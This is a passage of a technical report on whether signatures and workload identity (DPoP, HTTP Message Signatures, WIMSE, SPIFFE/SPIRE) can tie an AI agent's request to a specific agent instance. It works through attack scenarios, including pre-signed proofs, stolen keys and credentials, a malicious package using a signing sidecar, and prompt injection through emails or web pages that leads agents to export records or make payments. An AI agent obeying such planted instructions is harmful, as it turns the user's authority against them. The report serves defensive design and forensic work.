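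### Proofs prepared in advance

The client chooses the time in `iat`, and nothing stops it from choosing a time in the future. Suppose an intruder briefly gains control of one copy of planner-agent at 14:35, the token expires at 15:30, and the service accepts each proof for one minute. The intruder has the copy sign 55 proofs for the same address, one dated for each remaining minute, and takes them and the token. The intruder can then read customer records from any computer until 15:30 without ever having the key. If the service refuses repeated serial numbers, the intruder needs a separate proof for every request, which is only slightly more work.

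The resulting log would be misleading because it might show a valid signature at 15:10 from a copy that the vendor had shut down at 14:50. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that when someone can prepare proofs and take them elsewhere, the sender proves possession of a proof and not of the key. Their example is a bank employee who prepares proofs on a work computer and later uses them on another machine, where the bank's audit controls do not apply.

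The token hash limits the attack because nobody can prepare a proof for a token that does not exist yet. Prepared proofs become useless when the current token expires, so the standard recommends short-lived tokens for services that do not use nonces.

A server nonce is the better defence. The service refuses the first request with the error `use_dpop_nonce` and supplies the nonce, an unpredictable value, in a header. The client signs a new proof that includes the nonce and tries again. After that, the service can replace the nonce at any time by sending a new one with a successful response. If it changes the nonce every five minutes and soon stops accepting the old one, most of the 55 proofs are useless. A nonce also helps with attribution, because the client must have made the signature after the service issued the nonce. The same nonce may appear in many proofs, so the service still needs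 to track serial numbers to catch repeats.

Nonces do not help while the intruder can still run code in the client. Even if the key is stored in hardware that prevents its export, that code can request any number of signatures. The log then contains the right key and the current nonce for a request that the intruder made.

Fett and colleagues also describe an attacker who starts a new authorization from inside a compromised web application and binds the resulting token to the attacker's own key. The optional `dpop_jkt` parameter lets an honest client name its key at the start of an authorization, so that nobody else can redeem the resulting code.

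Refresh tokens are a less obvious weakness for agent platforms. When a client has no credentials of its own, the authorization server must tie its refresh token to the DPoP key. If the client has credentials, as a vendor's registered product usually would, the server relies on those instead. This lets the vendor change keys freely, but a thief who took both the vendor's client credentials and Alice's refresh token could generate a new key and obtain a valid token for it. The log would show Alice, planner-agent and a fingerprint that belonged to none of the vendor's copies. Investigators would spot this only if the vendor kept a list of its copies' keys.

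It is therefore hard to say how much DPoP would have protected Drift's customers. An attacker with only the access tokens could not have used them at a service that checked proofs. But if the same break-in had also exposed signing keys, or client credentials along with refresh tokens, the attacker could still have gained access.

### What a DPoP proof leaves out

A DPoP proof covers the method and address of a request and almost nothing else. It omits the query, so a proof for `/customers?limit=10` is equally valid for `/customers?limit=80000`. It also omits the body, which usually carries the instructions in a request that changes something. Suppose planner-agent sends a POST request to `/exports` with a body that says where to deliver the file. The signature would show that someone with the key made a proof for a POST to `/exports`, but not which destination that sender chose.

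Fett and colleagues deliberately left the request body out of the DPoP proof because software along the way is allowed to make many small changes to an HTTP message, and a signature over the whole message would often fail even when nobody had tampered with it. They rely on TLS to protect the rest of the request, which is usually enough for a direct connection. If a proxy ends the TLS connection, however, it can read and change the body without invalidating the proof. The standard allows developers to add claims to a proof, such as a hash of the body, but the service must be set up to check them.

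### HTTP Message Signatures

Backman, Richer and Sporny's standard, RFC 9421, lets the signer choose which parts of a message to sign. These can include the method, the full address with its query, a single query parameter, the status code of a response, and any header. The signer and the service each build a text called the signature base from their own copy of the message, following the same rules. For the export request it might look like this:

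```
"@method": POST
"@target-uri": https://records.enterprise.example/exports?format=csv
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the body):
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@target-uri" "content-digest")
    ;created=1773066720;nonce="b3k9x2"
```

The last entry, shown here on two lines, lists what the signature covers and when the client signed. The client signs the whole text and sends the signature and the list as two headers. The service rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. Because both sides build the text by the same rules, a proxy can reorder the headers or convert the message to a different version of HTTP without breaking the signature.

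The signature covers the body only through the Content-Digest header, which contains a hash of the body. The service must therefore check that the signature covers this header and that the hash matches the body it received. Backman and colleagues warn that a service that skips the second check would accept a substituted body. An attacker could change the destination of the export and leave the old hash in place, and the signature would still be valid.

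RFC 9421 is flexible, so two parties must agree on which parts of a message to sign, how to find the right public key and which algorithms to allow before they can use it. Any part they leave unsigned can be changed without breaking the signature, but if they sign too much, a harmless change by a proxy will break it. RFC 9421 warns that an operator whose signatures keep failing may turn off the check. The service would still answer requests normally, and a test that used only valid signatures would not reveal that the check was off.

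The standard also permits a shared secret in place of a key pair. This is faster, but the service then holds the same secret as the agent and could have produced the signature itself, so the signature is weaker as later evidence.

### WIMSE proofs

The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group is adapting both approaches for software that calls other software. Its *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines a certificate for use with TLS and a Workload Identity Token for use inside requests. The token names a piece of running software and links that name to a public key. The group's earlier draft, *WIMSE Workload to Workload* (2025), offered two ways for a sender to prove that it has the key, and the designers expected to have to pick one. The group has since developed each in a separate draft.

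*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) describes the simpler one, which resembles DPoP. The proof is a signed JWT with an intended recipient (`aud`), an expiry time (`exp`), a serial number (`jti`) and a hash of the sender's identity token (`wth`). It must also include hashes of any other tokens in the request that describe the user or what the user has authorized. One signature therefore covers both the software's name and Alice's authorization, whereas a DPoP proof covers just one access token.

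In other ways the WIMSE proof covers less than DPoP does. It has no standard claim for the request method, so the same proof could accompany a request to read a record or to delete it, if both used the same address. It also has no standard claim for a server nonce, so an intruder could presumably prepare these proofs in advance too, though they would work only until the identity token expired. Campbell and Schwenkschuster say their proof does not protect against a malicious proxy, because it leaves most of the request unsigned.

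They also try to stop services from mixing strong and weak credentials. The proof takes the bearer token's usual place in the Authorization header, and a service must not use a bearer token from the same request to decide who is calling. Services also must not log complete proofs by default, since someone who read the log might be able to reuse one. A service can log a proof's serial number instead, but the serial number alone isn't enough to check the signature.

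*WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) settles most of the choices that RFC 9421 leaves open. The sender must sign the method, the path, the query and its identity token. If the request has a body, the sender must also include and sign a Content-Digest header, and the recipient must recompute the hash. Under these rules, a signature on the export request would cover the destination.

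The signature does not cover the host name because proxies often rewrite it. Instead, the sender writes the intended recipient into a signed parameter called `wimse-aud`, which the service compares with a list in its own configuration. The service must not take the expected value from the request, since an attacker could have written it there.

The same draft lets the service sign its response. A client can insist on this, and the signed response must repeat the nonce from the request so that nobody can reuse an old response for a new request. For the 14:32 export, the vendor would have the records service's signed statement of what it returned, which neither DPoP nor mutual TLS provides. Salowey and Sheffer recommend signed responses but do not generally require them, partly because very large or streamed responses are hard to sign. A download of 80,000 customer records might well be too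 large to sign easily.

The nonce in these requests comes from the sender, unlike the one in DPoP. It helps a service recognise a message it has already seen, but does not show that the sender made the signature recently. The draft does not require servers in a cluster to share their lists of used nonces, so a copied message may still succeed at a different server.

### Where the key is kept

All these methods protect a stolen token only if the thief does not also get the key. Krishnan and colleagues doubt that DPoP meets this condition in AI agents. A program normally makes its own DPoP key and stores it next to its tokens. They argue that an attacker who uses hidden instructions to make an agent reveal its token can probably get the key the same way. The key for mutual TLS can instead sit in a sidecar, a separate program that the agent cannot read.

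The danger they describe is real, but it depends more on where developers put keys than on which protocol they choose. Fett and colleagues also discuss keeping DPoP keys in hardware or software modules that will not export them, and a harness could keep a DPoP key away from the language model, as Kasselman and colleagues require for all credentials. Conversely, Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that without a sidecar, the TLS key sits in the same process as the agent. Under any of these protocols, the service cannot see where the sender keeps its key, so its log cannot distinguish a key in a protected chip from one in a text file.

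A sidecar can make attribution harder. If twenty agents on one machine send their requests through the same sidecar, and it uses one certificate for all of them, the key identifies only the sidecar. Investigators may then have more candidates to consider than if each agent had its own key, even if those separate keys were less protected against theft. They still have to connect a valid signature to a particular agent.

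### What the methods cost

Mutual TLS needs one client signature per connection, which can stay open for hundreds of requests, while DPoP needs one signature per request. Krishnan and colleagues compare the two patterns for a chain of *N* agents that each make *M* requests. DPoP needs *N* × *M* signatures, and their own proposal needs *N*, assuming one token and one lasting connection per agent. For three agents making 200 requests each, the totals are 600 and three.

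Under the session-bound proposal, the service saves work only if it records which tokens it has already checked on each connection, storing a connection identifier and a 32-byte hash per entry. Otherwise it has to check the signature on every request, as with DPoP. The draft also advises services to reject proofs more than 300 seconds old, so on a long connection to a service that keeps no such record, the client would presumably have to sign again every five minutes.

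Krishnan and colleagues count signatures but give no timings, so their comparison does not show how much an agent would slow down. A trip across the network usually takes much longer than a signature, so for most agents the most noticeable delay with DPoP is likely to be the extra round trip when a service refuses a request and supplies a new nonce. On a busy system, the service's memory use may matter more. A service that receives 1,000 requests a second and accepts proofs for a minute has to store about 60,000 serial numbers to catch every repeat, and share them among all its servers.

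| Method | What the sender signs | How often | Through a proxy that ends TLS | Body | Added latency | What the service stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | A hash of the handshake | Once per connection | The service relies on the proxy's word | Not signed, but TLS protects it as far as the proxy or service | One signature and check per connection | Nothing extra per request |
| TLS-session-bound token (draft) | The connection's exporter value, token hash and time | Once per token on each connection | Only if the proxy runs beside the service | Not signed, but TLS protects it | One signature per token and connection; checks may be per request | Optionally, one small entry per token and connection |
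| DPoP | Method, address without query, token hash, time, serial number and any nonce | Every request | Yes, if the service knows the address the client used | No | One signature and check per request, plus a round trip when the service demands a nonce | Recent serial numbers and nonces, if it uses them |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Whatever parts the two sides agree on | Every signed message | Yes, if the proxy leaves the signed parts intact | Yes, if they include Content-Digest and the service checks it | One signature and check per message, plus a hash of the body if covered | Recent nonces, if it checks for repeats |
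| WIMSE HTTP signatures (draft) | Method, path, query, identity token, recipient and body hash | Every request, and optionally the response | Yes, if the proxy leaves the signed parts intact | Yes, always | As above, and again for a signed response | Recent nonces, if it checks for repeats |
| WIMSE Workload Proof Token (draft) | Recipient, expiry, serial number and hashes of the tokens | Usually every request | Yes, but the proxy can change the unsigned parts | No | One signature and check per proof | Recent serial numbers, if it checks for repeats |

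## From a valid signature to a responsible agent

When the records service checks the signature on the 14:32 request, it learns that someone able to use a particular private key, K, signed that request. To conclude that agent instance A exported the records and is to blame for it, an investigator has to add four premises:

1. Only one running process could use K.
2. Someone trustworthy recorded that K belongs to A.
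3. A's model chose the action.
4. A was following its principal, and not text that somebody else had planted in a web page or an email.

How many of these facts someone needs depends on what they want to do. A security team that has to shut down the right copy needs only the two about the key. A vendor deciding whether to replace the model also has to know that the model chose the export. Whether A was following Alice's instructions or a planted text matters for blame, but the security team would shut A down in either case.

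Doubts about the premises add up. An investigator who is 95% sure of each of the four, for unrelated reasons, should be only about 81% sure that all four are true.

### Who could use the key

The premise is false if the vendor builds K into the file it uses to start every copy of planner-agent. A forgotten backup may also contain K. The log entry does not show how many copies of K exist, so investigators have to ask the vendor how it makes and stores its keys.

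Giving each agent its own key is less useful if the agents share a computer, because programs running under the same operating-system account can usually read each other's files. If twenty agents run under one account and keep their keys in ordinary files, each key has at least twenty possible users, plus whoever administers the machine. Agents on personal laptops run alongside everything else the owner has installed. In his draft profile for agent instances, McGuinness warns that if a process extracts such an agent's key and the current signed statement vouching for it, that process can act as the agent until they expire. He recommends keeping the key in the operating system's keystore or in hardware, and making the statements short-lived.

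A keystore makes a key harder to copy, but an intruder inside the client can still request signatures. InfoQ's *The DPoP Storage Paradox* describes this problem in web browsers, where a malicious script can sign with a key it cannot read. An IETF draft on browser-based applications lists sending requests through the user's browser as a separate attack from stealing tokens.

An agent whose key sits in a sidecar has the same weakness. If a software package inside A contains malicious code, that code can send the sidecar a request just as A does, and the sidecar will sign it. The sidecar is still the only process that can use K, but the investigator needs to show that only A could get K to sign. That depends on which programs can reach the sidecar, whether it checks which process sent each request, and whether it keeps a log. Even a sidecar that checks and logs every request would attribute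 the malicious package's request to A, because it came from A's process, and would not detect that the malicious code was controlling that process.

### Who linked the key to the agent

Even if the vendor has done all this well and only one process could have used K, somebody still has to know which process it was. McGuinness considers the objection that DPoP already separates the copies if each has its own key, and replies that this doesn't identify any of them.

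Nobody vouches for a DPoP key, so any process can generate one and start using it without showing that it is a genuine copy of planner-agent. McGuinness adds, correctly, that the key itself does not belong to any particular client identifier. But the token contains both the client identifier and K's fingerprint, so if the authorization server checked the vendor's credentials first, the service can infer that whoever brought K had those credentials. All the vendor's copies of planner-agent may have the same credentials, though, and a thief may have them too.

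The fingerprint in an entry such as `jkt = "9aBQ..."` identifies a copy only if a table matches fingerprints to copies. A vendor can keep such a table, but DPoP does not require one. Without it, investigators can still use the fingerprint to group all the requests that K signed, but nobody knows which key to block when a copy turns out to be compromised. McGuinness goes a little too far in saying that no such table exists for short-lived agents that make a new key whenever they start, and that the fingerprint on its own is useless to an investigator.

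A DPoP proof also doesn't show where an agent came from. In McGuinness's example, a parent agent called planner-7f3c starts a helper called search-sub-92ae, which has its own key. The helper's proofs contain that key and nothing about the parent. If an attacker had compromised the parent and investigators stopped only the helper, the parent could start another one.

Mutual TLS can fill some of these gaps. An issuer that has checked a running program can name it in a certificate, and can sometimes revoke the certificate later. But the certificate is presented only on the agent's own connection, so downstream services and audit tools that receive only tokens don't get it.

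Naming agents makes investigators depend on whoever assigns the names. McGuinness's draft treats keys as "binding material, not identity." Under the draft, an attester, a party that vouches for agent instances, gives each instance a name that stays the same when its key changes. If the attester gave one name to a whole pool of agents, investigators still would not be able to tell which one had acted. If it reused a name, they might investigate the wrong agent. The authorization server cannot detect either practice from the attester's signed statements.

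The attester can also mislead investigators while following its rules. McGuinness notes that anyone with a user's login for the agent platform can obtain a statement for their own key. If a thief does this with Alice's login, only the thief can use the new key. The record linking the key to an instance is genuine, but the instance is the thief's own program, listed under Alice's account.

### Who does the signing

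Even when the key can be traced to the right instance, the language model did not make the signature. Kasselman and colleagues bar the model from accessing any credentials, whether the agent's own or those the agent needs for tools and services. Yaron Sheffer, co-author of the WIMSE draft on HTTP signatures, asked for this rule in a June 2026 review, and the July version of Kasselman and colleagues' draft includes it. The IETF's WIMSE working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with one of its own.

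An agent that follows the rule produces a signed request in roughly this way:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps.
2. The model returns text that proposes an action, such as reading `/customers`.
3. The harness turns the text into a request.
4. The harness, or a separate component that has K, signs the request and sends it.

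Bu (2026), replying to Sheffer in *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, argued for a separate component that would receive a narrowly defined request, check it against a policy and reject it if necessary. The software that communicates with the model would have no keys.

In any of these designs, the signature shows that the harness or the signing component handled the request, but not that a model proposed it. Harnesses send many requests on their own, for instance when they retry after an error. If the model proposed a single export of all 80,000 customers and the records service returned 100 at a time, the harness might sign 800 requests to collect them. A bug in the harness could also change a request after the model proposed it.

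Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as the program that repeatedly calls a model and acts on its output. The model is external to the program, which authenticates itself to the model just as it does to a tool, so the identity in their scheme belongs to the program. To establish what the model chose, investigators need the program's record of the model's output, and they have to trust whoever kept it. The draft recommends that operators be able to reconstruct a whole task, but its minimum list of things to log includes neither the model nor its output.

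Giving the model the key would not make the signature better evidence of the model's choice. A key in a prompt passes through the harness and the servers that run the model, and both may log it, so even more parties could use it.

Some companies send the requests of many agents through one gateway. Suppose 200 agents share a gateway that signs everything with its own key. What the records service can learn depends on what else the gateway does:

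- If it only signs, the signature identifies just the gateway, as with a shared sidecar.
- If it checks each agent's credential and includes the agent's name in what it signs, the service has the gateway's word that, say, instance 0417 made the request.
- If it also passes on the agent's own signature intact, the service can check that signature without relying on the gateway.

When a gateway only signs requests, its log may still show which agent was calling. Investigators can match that log to the service's log if both record the same request number, or if few enough requests arrived at about the same time.

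*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes a similar trade-off for the checks that decide whether an agent may act. Checks close to the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass than checks at the service, which often can identify only the credential's holder. The trade-off also applies to evidence, because the vendor's harness has the fullest record of why an agent acted, but the service's record is more independent.

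### Whose instructions the agent followed

In prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into something an agent is likely to read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Surapani and colleagues give an example that runs roughly as follows:

1. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the emails contains text asking for a payment.
3. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the limit that the user had allowed only reading.
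4. The finance agent calls a payment service with a valid credential.
5. The service confirms who is calling and makes the payment.

Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for an attacker. The service cannot detect that the instruction came from an email rather than the user.

No signature check can catch this, because everything it examines is valid. A signed the request with its own key, used a token that Alice had approved, and sent the request to the intended address. A legitimate export request and an injected one could be identical apart from their serial numbers and times. If A also signed the body, the signature would show only that nobody had altered the attacker's chosen destination in transit. McGuinness acknowledges in his draft that naming an instance does not constrain what it does within its permissions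 after a prompt injection.

Suppose Alice had asked planner-agent to summarise customer complaints, but it had followed an instruction on a web page to export everything. The log would correctly record Alice's account, planner-agent and K's fingerprint. A reader might well blame Alice, who did approve `customers:read`.

To find the real source of the instruction, investigators need a record of what the agent had read. Surapani and colleagues distinguish tracing authority (who delegated what to whom) from tracing content (where each piece of text came from and where it could go). Tokens and signatures help mainly with authority. Even a complete record of the content would show only that the model's input included the planted text when it acted. Investigators could rerun the task without the text to see whether the model still exported the records, but they would need many runs because a model's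 output can vary between them.

A separate signing component like the one Bu describes would help in some cases, since it applies its policy even when an injection has fooled the model. If the policy forbids sending customer records to outside addresses, the component refuses any request to do so, and the refusal is a clue that an injection may have occurred. But the component signs any request the policy allows, even if it came from an injection.

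Alice's approval of the particular export would be better evidence of what she wanted. Under Kasselman and colleagues' draft, an authorization server can ask her to confirm a request on her phone, and the agent must not treat a click in its own window as sufficient authorization. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such requests start to approve them mechanically, and want each request to show the operation, its details and the sources that influenced it. If the message on Alice's phone said only "export customers", her approval would not show that she wanted the records to leave the company.

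### What a partial proof is good for

An investigator who cannot establish all four premises still learns a lot from a valid signature. If the service checks proofs as Fett and colleagues require, the investigator can rule out outside thieves who have only a token. The remaining candidates are those who could use K, get something else to sign with it, or influence what A did. In a case like Drift's, if a thief's request had carried a valid proof, investigators would have known to look for a break-in where the vendor kept its keys and client credentials.

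The signature also gives investigators a place to start. If the service, the signing component and the harness all keep honest logs, investigators can work backwards from the request:

| What the logs show | Likely explanation | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| The service received a request signed with K, but the signing component has no record of it | Somebody copied K | Machines, backups and files that have held K |
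| The signing component has a record, but the harness does not | Another program asked for the signature | Programs that could reach the signing component |
| The harness has a record, but the model proposed nothing like it | A retry, a bug or tampering | The harness's code and the packages it uses |
| The model proposed the action, but nothing in the user's request explains it | Prompt injection or a mistake by the model | Everything the agent read beforehand |

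An intruder who controls the harness can falsify its log, so the comparison works best when different people control the logs. With an ordinary bearer token, the first mismatch cannot occur, because there is no signing component to compare with the service.

### What other evidence could add

Surapani and colleagues compare six kinds of credential for agents and conclude that none is sufficient alone. A static API key cannot be limited to one task or show which person or chain of agents is behind a request. An OAuth permission such as `email.send` does not specify the task or the recipient. An OpenID Connect assertion, a signed statement that a user has logged in, identifies the human but does not authorise the agent's action. Proof-of-possession makes replay harder but does not show that the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose. Workload identity names the running software but does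 not show whom it is working for. Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials could carry claims about an agent and its owner between organisations, but the rules on who may issue and revoke them are immature.

The comparison rests on the authors' reading of the literature and not on tests, and it is mostly about limiting what agents can do. An overly broad permission is a serious problem for that purpose, but it matters much less to someone trying to work out which agent sent a request. For attribution, the mechanisms contribute roughly as follows:

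| Mechanism | Only A could use K or get it to sign | K belongs to A | A's model chose the action | A was following its principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload identity | Helps a little, because the keys are short-lived | Yes for a piece of software, and for one instance if each has its own name | No | No |
| Agent-instance claims and delegation chains | No | Yes, if the attester is reliable, and they can also name the agents that started A | No, though they may name the model the platform configured | They name the principal but not the source of an instruction |
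| Hardware attestation | Can rule out copies of K, but not programs that ask for signatures | Can show what software was running | Only indirectly, by showing that a harness that logs the model's output was running | No |
| Harness and platform logs | Partly, if they record who asked for each signature | Yes, if they record each instance's key | Yes, if investigators trust them | Partly, if they include what A read |
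| Approval by the principal | No | No | No | Partly, for the action the principal saw |

Much of this evidence has to come from whoever runs the agent. In the review that Bu replied to, Sheffer called workload identity a good fit for organisations that build and manage their own software, but a much poorer fit for those that buy or rent agents. A customer may have little ability to check a vendor's agent or control its identity. The enterprise in the 14:32 incident is in that position with planner-agent.

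## Workload identity: naming software by where it runs

A signature can identify an agent only if someone trustworthy has linked the key to that agent. This is hard for an agent that has just started, because it does not yet have a key or password to prove its identity. The vendor could keep credentials in a vault, a service that gives secrets to programs entitled to them, but the agent would then need a credential for the vault. Building that first credential into the program's file would bring back the problem of a shared key.

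SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that avoids this problem. A trusted component on the same machine checks how and where a program is running, then gives it a name and a short-lived credential, so the program doesn't need a secret beforehand. Engineers call such a program a workload, and its name and credential a workload identity.

The name is a SPIFFE ID, which looks like a web address, for instance `spiffe://vendor.example/planner-agent`. The first part, `vendor.example`, names the trust domain, which is all the systems that rely on one signing authority. The vendor chooses the rest. A signed document called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document) carries the name.

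### How SPIRE gives a program its name

SPIRE is the best-known software for issuing SVIDs. It has a central server, which signs the SVIDs, and a helper program on every machine. Its developers call the helper the SPIRE agent, though it is not an AI agent.

An administrator first registers the workload. Suppose the vendor runs planner-agent on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across many machines. In simplified form, the registration entry might be:

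```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://vendor.example/planner-agent
Parent:     the SPIRE agents on the vendor's machines
Selectors:  Kubernetes namespace = agents
            Kubernetes service account = planner-agent
```

The selectors are the properties a program must have to receive the name. Here it must run in a particular area of Kubernetes under a particular account. On an ordinary Unix machine, the selectors might be a user number or the location of the program's file. Otsuka and colleagues add the hash of the container image, the packaged software from which a copy of the program starts.

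SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the rest of the process, using a machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS) as its example:

1. The SPIRE agent starts and sends the server an identity document that AWS has issued for the machine. The server checks it with AWS. This step is called node attestation. Elsewhere the proof might be a single-use token or a key in a security chip.
2. The server gives the SPIRE agent its own SVID and sends it the registration entries that apply to that machine.
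3. The SPIRE agent requests an SVID for each entry, and the server signs them. The SPIRE agent stores them before any workload has asked for one.
4. A copy of planner-agent starts and asks the SPIRE agent for its identity over a local channel. It presents no credential.
5. The SPIRE agent gets the caller's process number from the operating system. It uses the number to look up the caller's properties, from the operating system itself or from the local Kubernetes software. This step is called workload attestation.
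6. The SPIRE agent compares the properties with the selectors, finds the matching entry and hands over the stored SVID.
7. Before the SVID expires, the SPIRE agent obtains a new one. According to Encryption Consulting, SVIDs commonly last an hour, and renewal comes at about half that time.

The server takes no part in step 5. It has checked the machine but relies on the SPIRE agent to check the program. An intruder with full control of a machine can therefore probably obtain every SVID stored there, but not SVIDs for entries the server never sent to that machine.

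Anyone who later reads the name in a log relies on AWS, the operating system, Kubernetes, both parts of SPIRE and the administrator who wrote the registration entry. If the administrator had set only the namespace as a selector, every program in that namespace could have obtained planner-agent's name, and the log would look the same.

### X.509-SVIDs, JWT-SVIDs and WIT-SVIDs

SPIFFE has three forms of SVID, and they do not all give a service the same evidence about the sender. A company's agents can therefore use SPIFFE without proving possession of a key.

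| | X.509-SVID | JWT-SVID | WIT-SVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A certificate | A signed token with a name, an audience and an expiry time | A signed token with a name and a public key |
| What the sender proves | That it can use the private key, by signing the TLS handshake | That it has a copy of the token | That it can use the private key, by signing something for each request |
| Through a proxy that ends TLS | The service relies on the proxy's word | The token reaches the service | The token and signature reach the service |
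| What a thief can do with a copy | Nothing without the private key | Use it at its intended audience until it expires | Nothing without the private key |

SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone*, the overview of the standard, states that an SVID can be "proven to belong to the presenter". That is true of the X.509-SVID and of the WIT-SVID, whose holder can sign requests with a WIMSE proof token or an HTTP signature. It does not seem true of a JWT-SVID, which Kasselman and colleagues class as a bearer credential. An example in the SPIFFE project's Go library puts a JWT-SVID in the Authorization header after the word `Bearer`. The client in that example checks the server's certificate but authenticates itself only with the token.

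All three forms can carry the same SPIFFE ID. If a log entry contains only `spiffe://vendor.example/planner-agent`, the caller may have produced a signature that only a few processes could have made, or it may have presented a string that somebody copied from a file. A service can easily remove this ambiguity by logging which form it received.

A bearer credential can also undermine a stronger credential that it is used to obtain. The IETF draft *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026) lets a client authenticate to an authorization server with any of the three forms. If a thief steals a JWT-SVID that planner-agent was about to use for this, and the server does not detect the reuse, the thief can get a token bound to their own DPoP key, as with other stolen client credentials. An agent that acts on its own behalf is most exposed, because the thief does not also need a user's refresh token.

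The WIT-SVID seems the best fit for agents whose requests pass through proxies, because it keeps the proof of possession. It is also the newest SVID, and the SPIFFE project marks *WIT-SVID* as incubating and *X509-SVID* as stable, so some platforms will probably use JWT-SVIDs behind their proxies for now.

### Ten replicas with one name

Suppose the vendor runs ten replicas (identical copies) of planner-agent on four machines under the entry above. All ten match the selectors, so they all receive the same SPIFFE ID. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a post from the networking company Solo.io, argues that SPIFFE works this way on Kubernetes today and that this suits agents badly. It rarely matters which replica of an ordinary web server handled a request, because any of them would have handled it in much the same way. It can matter with planner-agent, because one replica may have read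 a web page with hidden instructions that the other nine never saw.

The keys only partly distinguish the replicas. The SPIRE agent stores one X.509-SVID for each entry and gives it to every program that matches, so replicas on the same machine receive the same certificate and private key. The ten replicas therefore share four keys, one per machine. If the machines run three, three, two and two replicas, a certificate hash in the records service's log narrows the caller to two or three replicas.

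Other programs may match the entry. If planner-agent starts a helper inside its container, or the model has the harness run a shell command there, the new process has the same namespace and service account. It can then obtain planner-agent's SVID if it can reach the SPIRE agent. A selector for planner-agent's executable would exclude some of these processes, but not a helper that runs from the same executable.

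If a sidecar holds the certificate, the name identifies the sidecar's process, not the agent's, as NHI Mgmt Group's *SPIFFE for AI agents exposes the gap between identity and control* points out.

### A name for every session

The vendor could give each session its own name, such as `spiffe://vendor.example/planner-agent/session/8c1f`. It would have to run each session as a separate process or container, with some property that SPIRE can use to tell it from the others. Before each session's first request, the vendor would also need to create a registration entry, get the entry to the right machine and have the server sign an SVID.

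If planner-agent has 5,000 sessions open at a time and each lasts ten minutes, 500 start every minute. The vendor then has to add 720,000 entries a day and remove just as many. Signing that many SVIDs should be possible. In Security Boulevard's *AI, SPIFFE, and the Rise of Non-Human Identity* (2025), Pieter Kasselman writes that Uber issues more than a billion SPIFFE credentials a day, over a thousand times as many. But a single entry can produce many credentials through renewals, so it doesn't follow that SPIRE could handle that many new registrations.

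Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) rejects a similar idea, separate SPIFFE certificates for each user, because SPIRE is meant for long-lived workloads that register at deployment, while users log in and out. Red Hat instead uses mutual TLS to identify the calling service and a separate JWT to identify the user. Someone who steals the JWT still cannot get past mutual TLS, and an intruder in the service cannot forge a JWT for another user.

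That arrangement is sensible for access control, but in the 14:32 incident it would have identified only planner-agent and Alice, whose names were already in the log.

Naming each session would also change the access rules at the receiving service. A service that grants access only to `spiffe://vendor.example/planner-agent` would refuse `.../planner-agent/session/8c1f`, so its owner would have to accept every name that begins with the product's name. The owner would get a more precise log but would have to trust the vendor to control who gets names under that prefix.

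No choice of selectors can separate sessions that share a process, because SPIRE checks nothing finer than the process. If one process serves 200 users at once, the operating system reports the same process number whichever session causes the request for an SVID, and the SPIRE agent finds the same properties.

The vendor can then either split the process into 200, which uses more memory and makes each session slower to start, or let the harness report which session it is serving. SPIRE has not verified that report, so the log would identify one session out of 200 based only on the harness's own report.

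### When the certificate changes before the token expires

Under OAuth's mutual TLS method, a client needs a new access token whenever its certificate changes, and SPIRE changes certificates often. With a one-hour SVID and a one-hour token, the following could happen:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | SPIRE issues certificate A, valid until 15:00 |
| 14:20 | Planner-agent gets a token bound to the hash of A, valid until 15:20 |
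| 14:30 | SPIRE replaces A with certificate B |
| 14:40 | Planner-agent opens a new connection with B, and the service refuses the token |

The token had 40 minutes left. If agents request tokens at random moments in the half-hour cycle, the next certificate renewal comes after 15 minutes on average, a quarter of the token's lifetime. The fault may also be confusing to diagnose, because a connection that planner-agent opened before 14:30 still uses certificate A, and the token keeps working there until that connection closes.

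The simplest remedy is to request a new token after every renewal, though this increases traffic to the authorization server. Planner-agent could instead keep certificate A for the old token, but A expires at 15:00, so the token would still be unusable for its last twenty minutes.

Binding the token to a public key instead of a certificate does not help by itself, because SPIFFE issues fresh keys with each credential, according to Kasselman and colleagues. A cleaner solution is to use the SVID only to authenticate to the authorization server and to bind the token to a separate DPoP key, which planner-agent can keep for as long as it runs. If each replica makes its own DPoP key, replicas that share a certificate can also be told apart.

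Renewals also complicate the log. A machine that renews its certificate every half-hour goes through 48 a day, so the four machines in the example go through 192. An investigator who has only the hashes cannot tell which certificates belong to the same machine. All 192 share one SPIFFE ID, so that doesn't separate them either. To sort them by machine, the investigator needs the vendor's record of which SPIRE agent requested each certificate, if that record exists.

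### Agents as workloads

Kasselman and colleagues start their draft from the premise that "Agents are workloads". In their view, an agent needs a name and credentials like any other running program, and existing standards can supply them. They object that many teams are inventing new schemes without knowing these standards, which wastes effort and produces systems that cannot work together.

The draft builds on the IETF WIMSE group's architecture, which covers both mutual TLS and signed requests. According to Teleport's *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity and What It Doesn’t*, the IETF chartered the group in March 2024 to address needs that SPIFFE had not met. Teleport's main complaint is that SPIFFE names a workload but does not define what it may do.

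A WIMSE identifier is an address-like name that is unique within a trust domain, and a SPIFFE ID is one example. Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one, and to keep it for the lifetime of the workload identity so that audit records remain consistent. Whether this solves the attribution problem depends on what counts as one agent. If the vendor treats planner-agent as a single workload with ten replicas, one shared name satisfies the rule, but if it treats each replica as an agent, it needs ten names.

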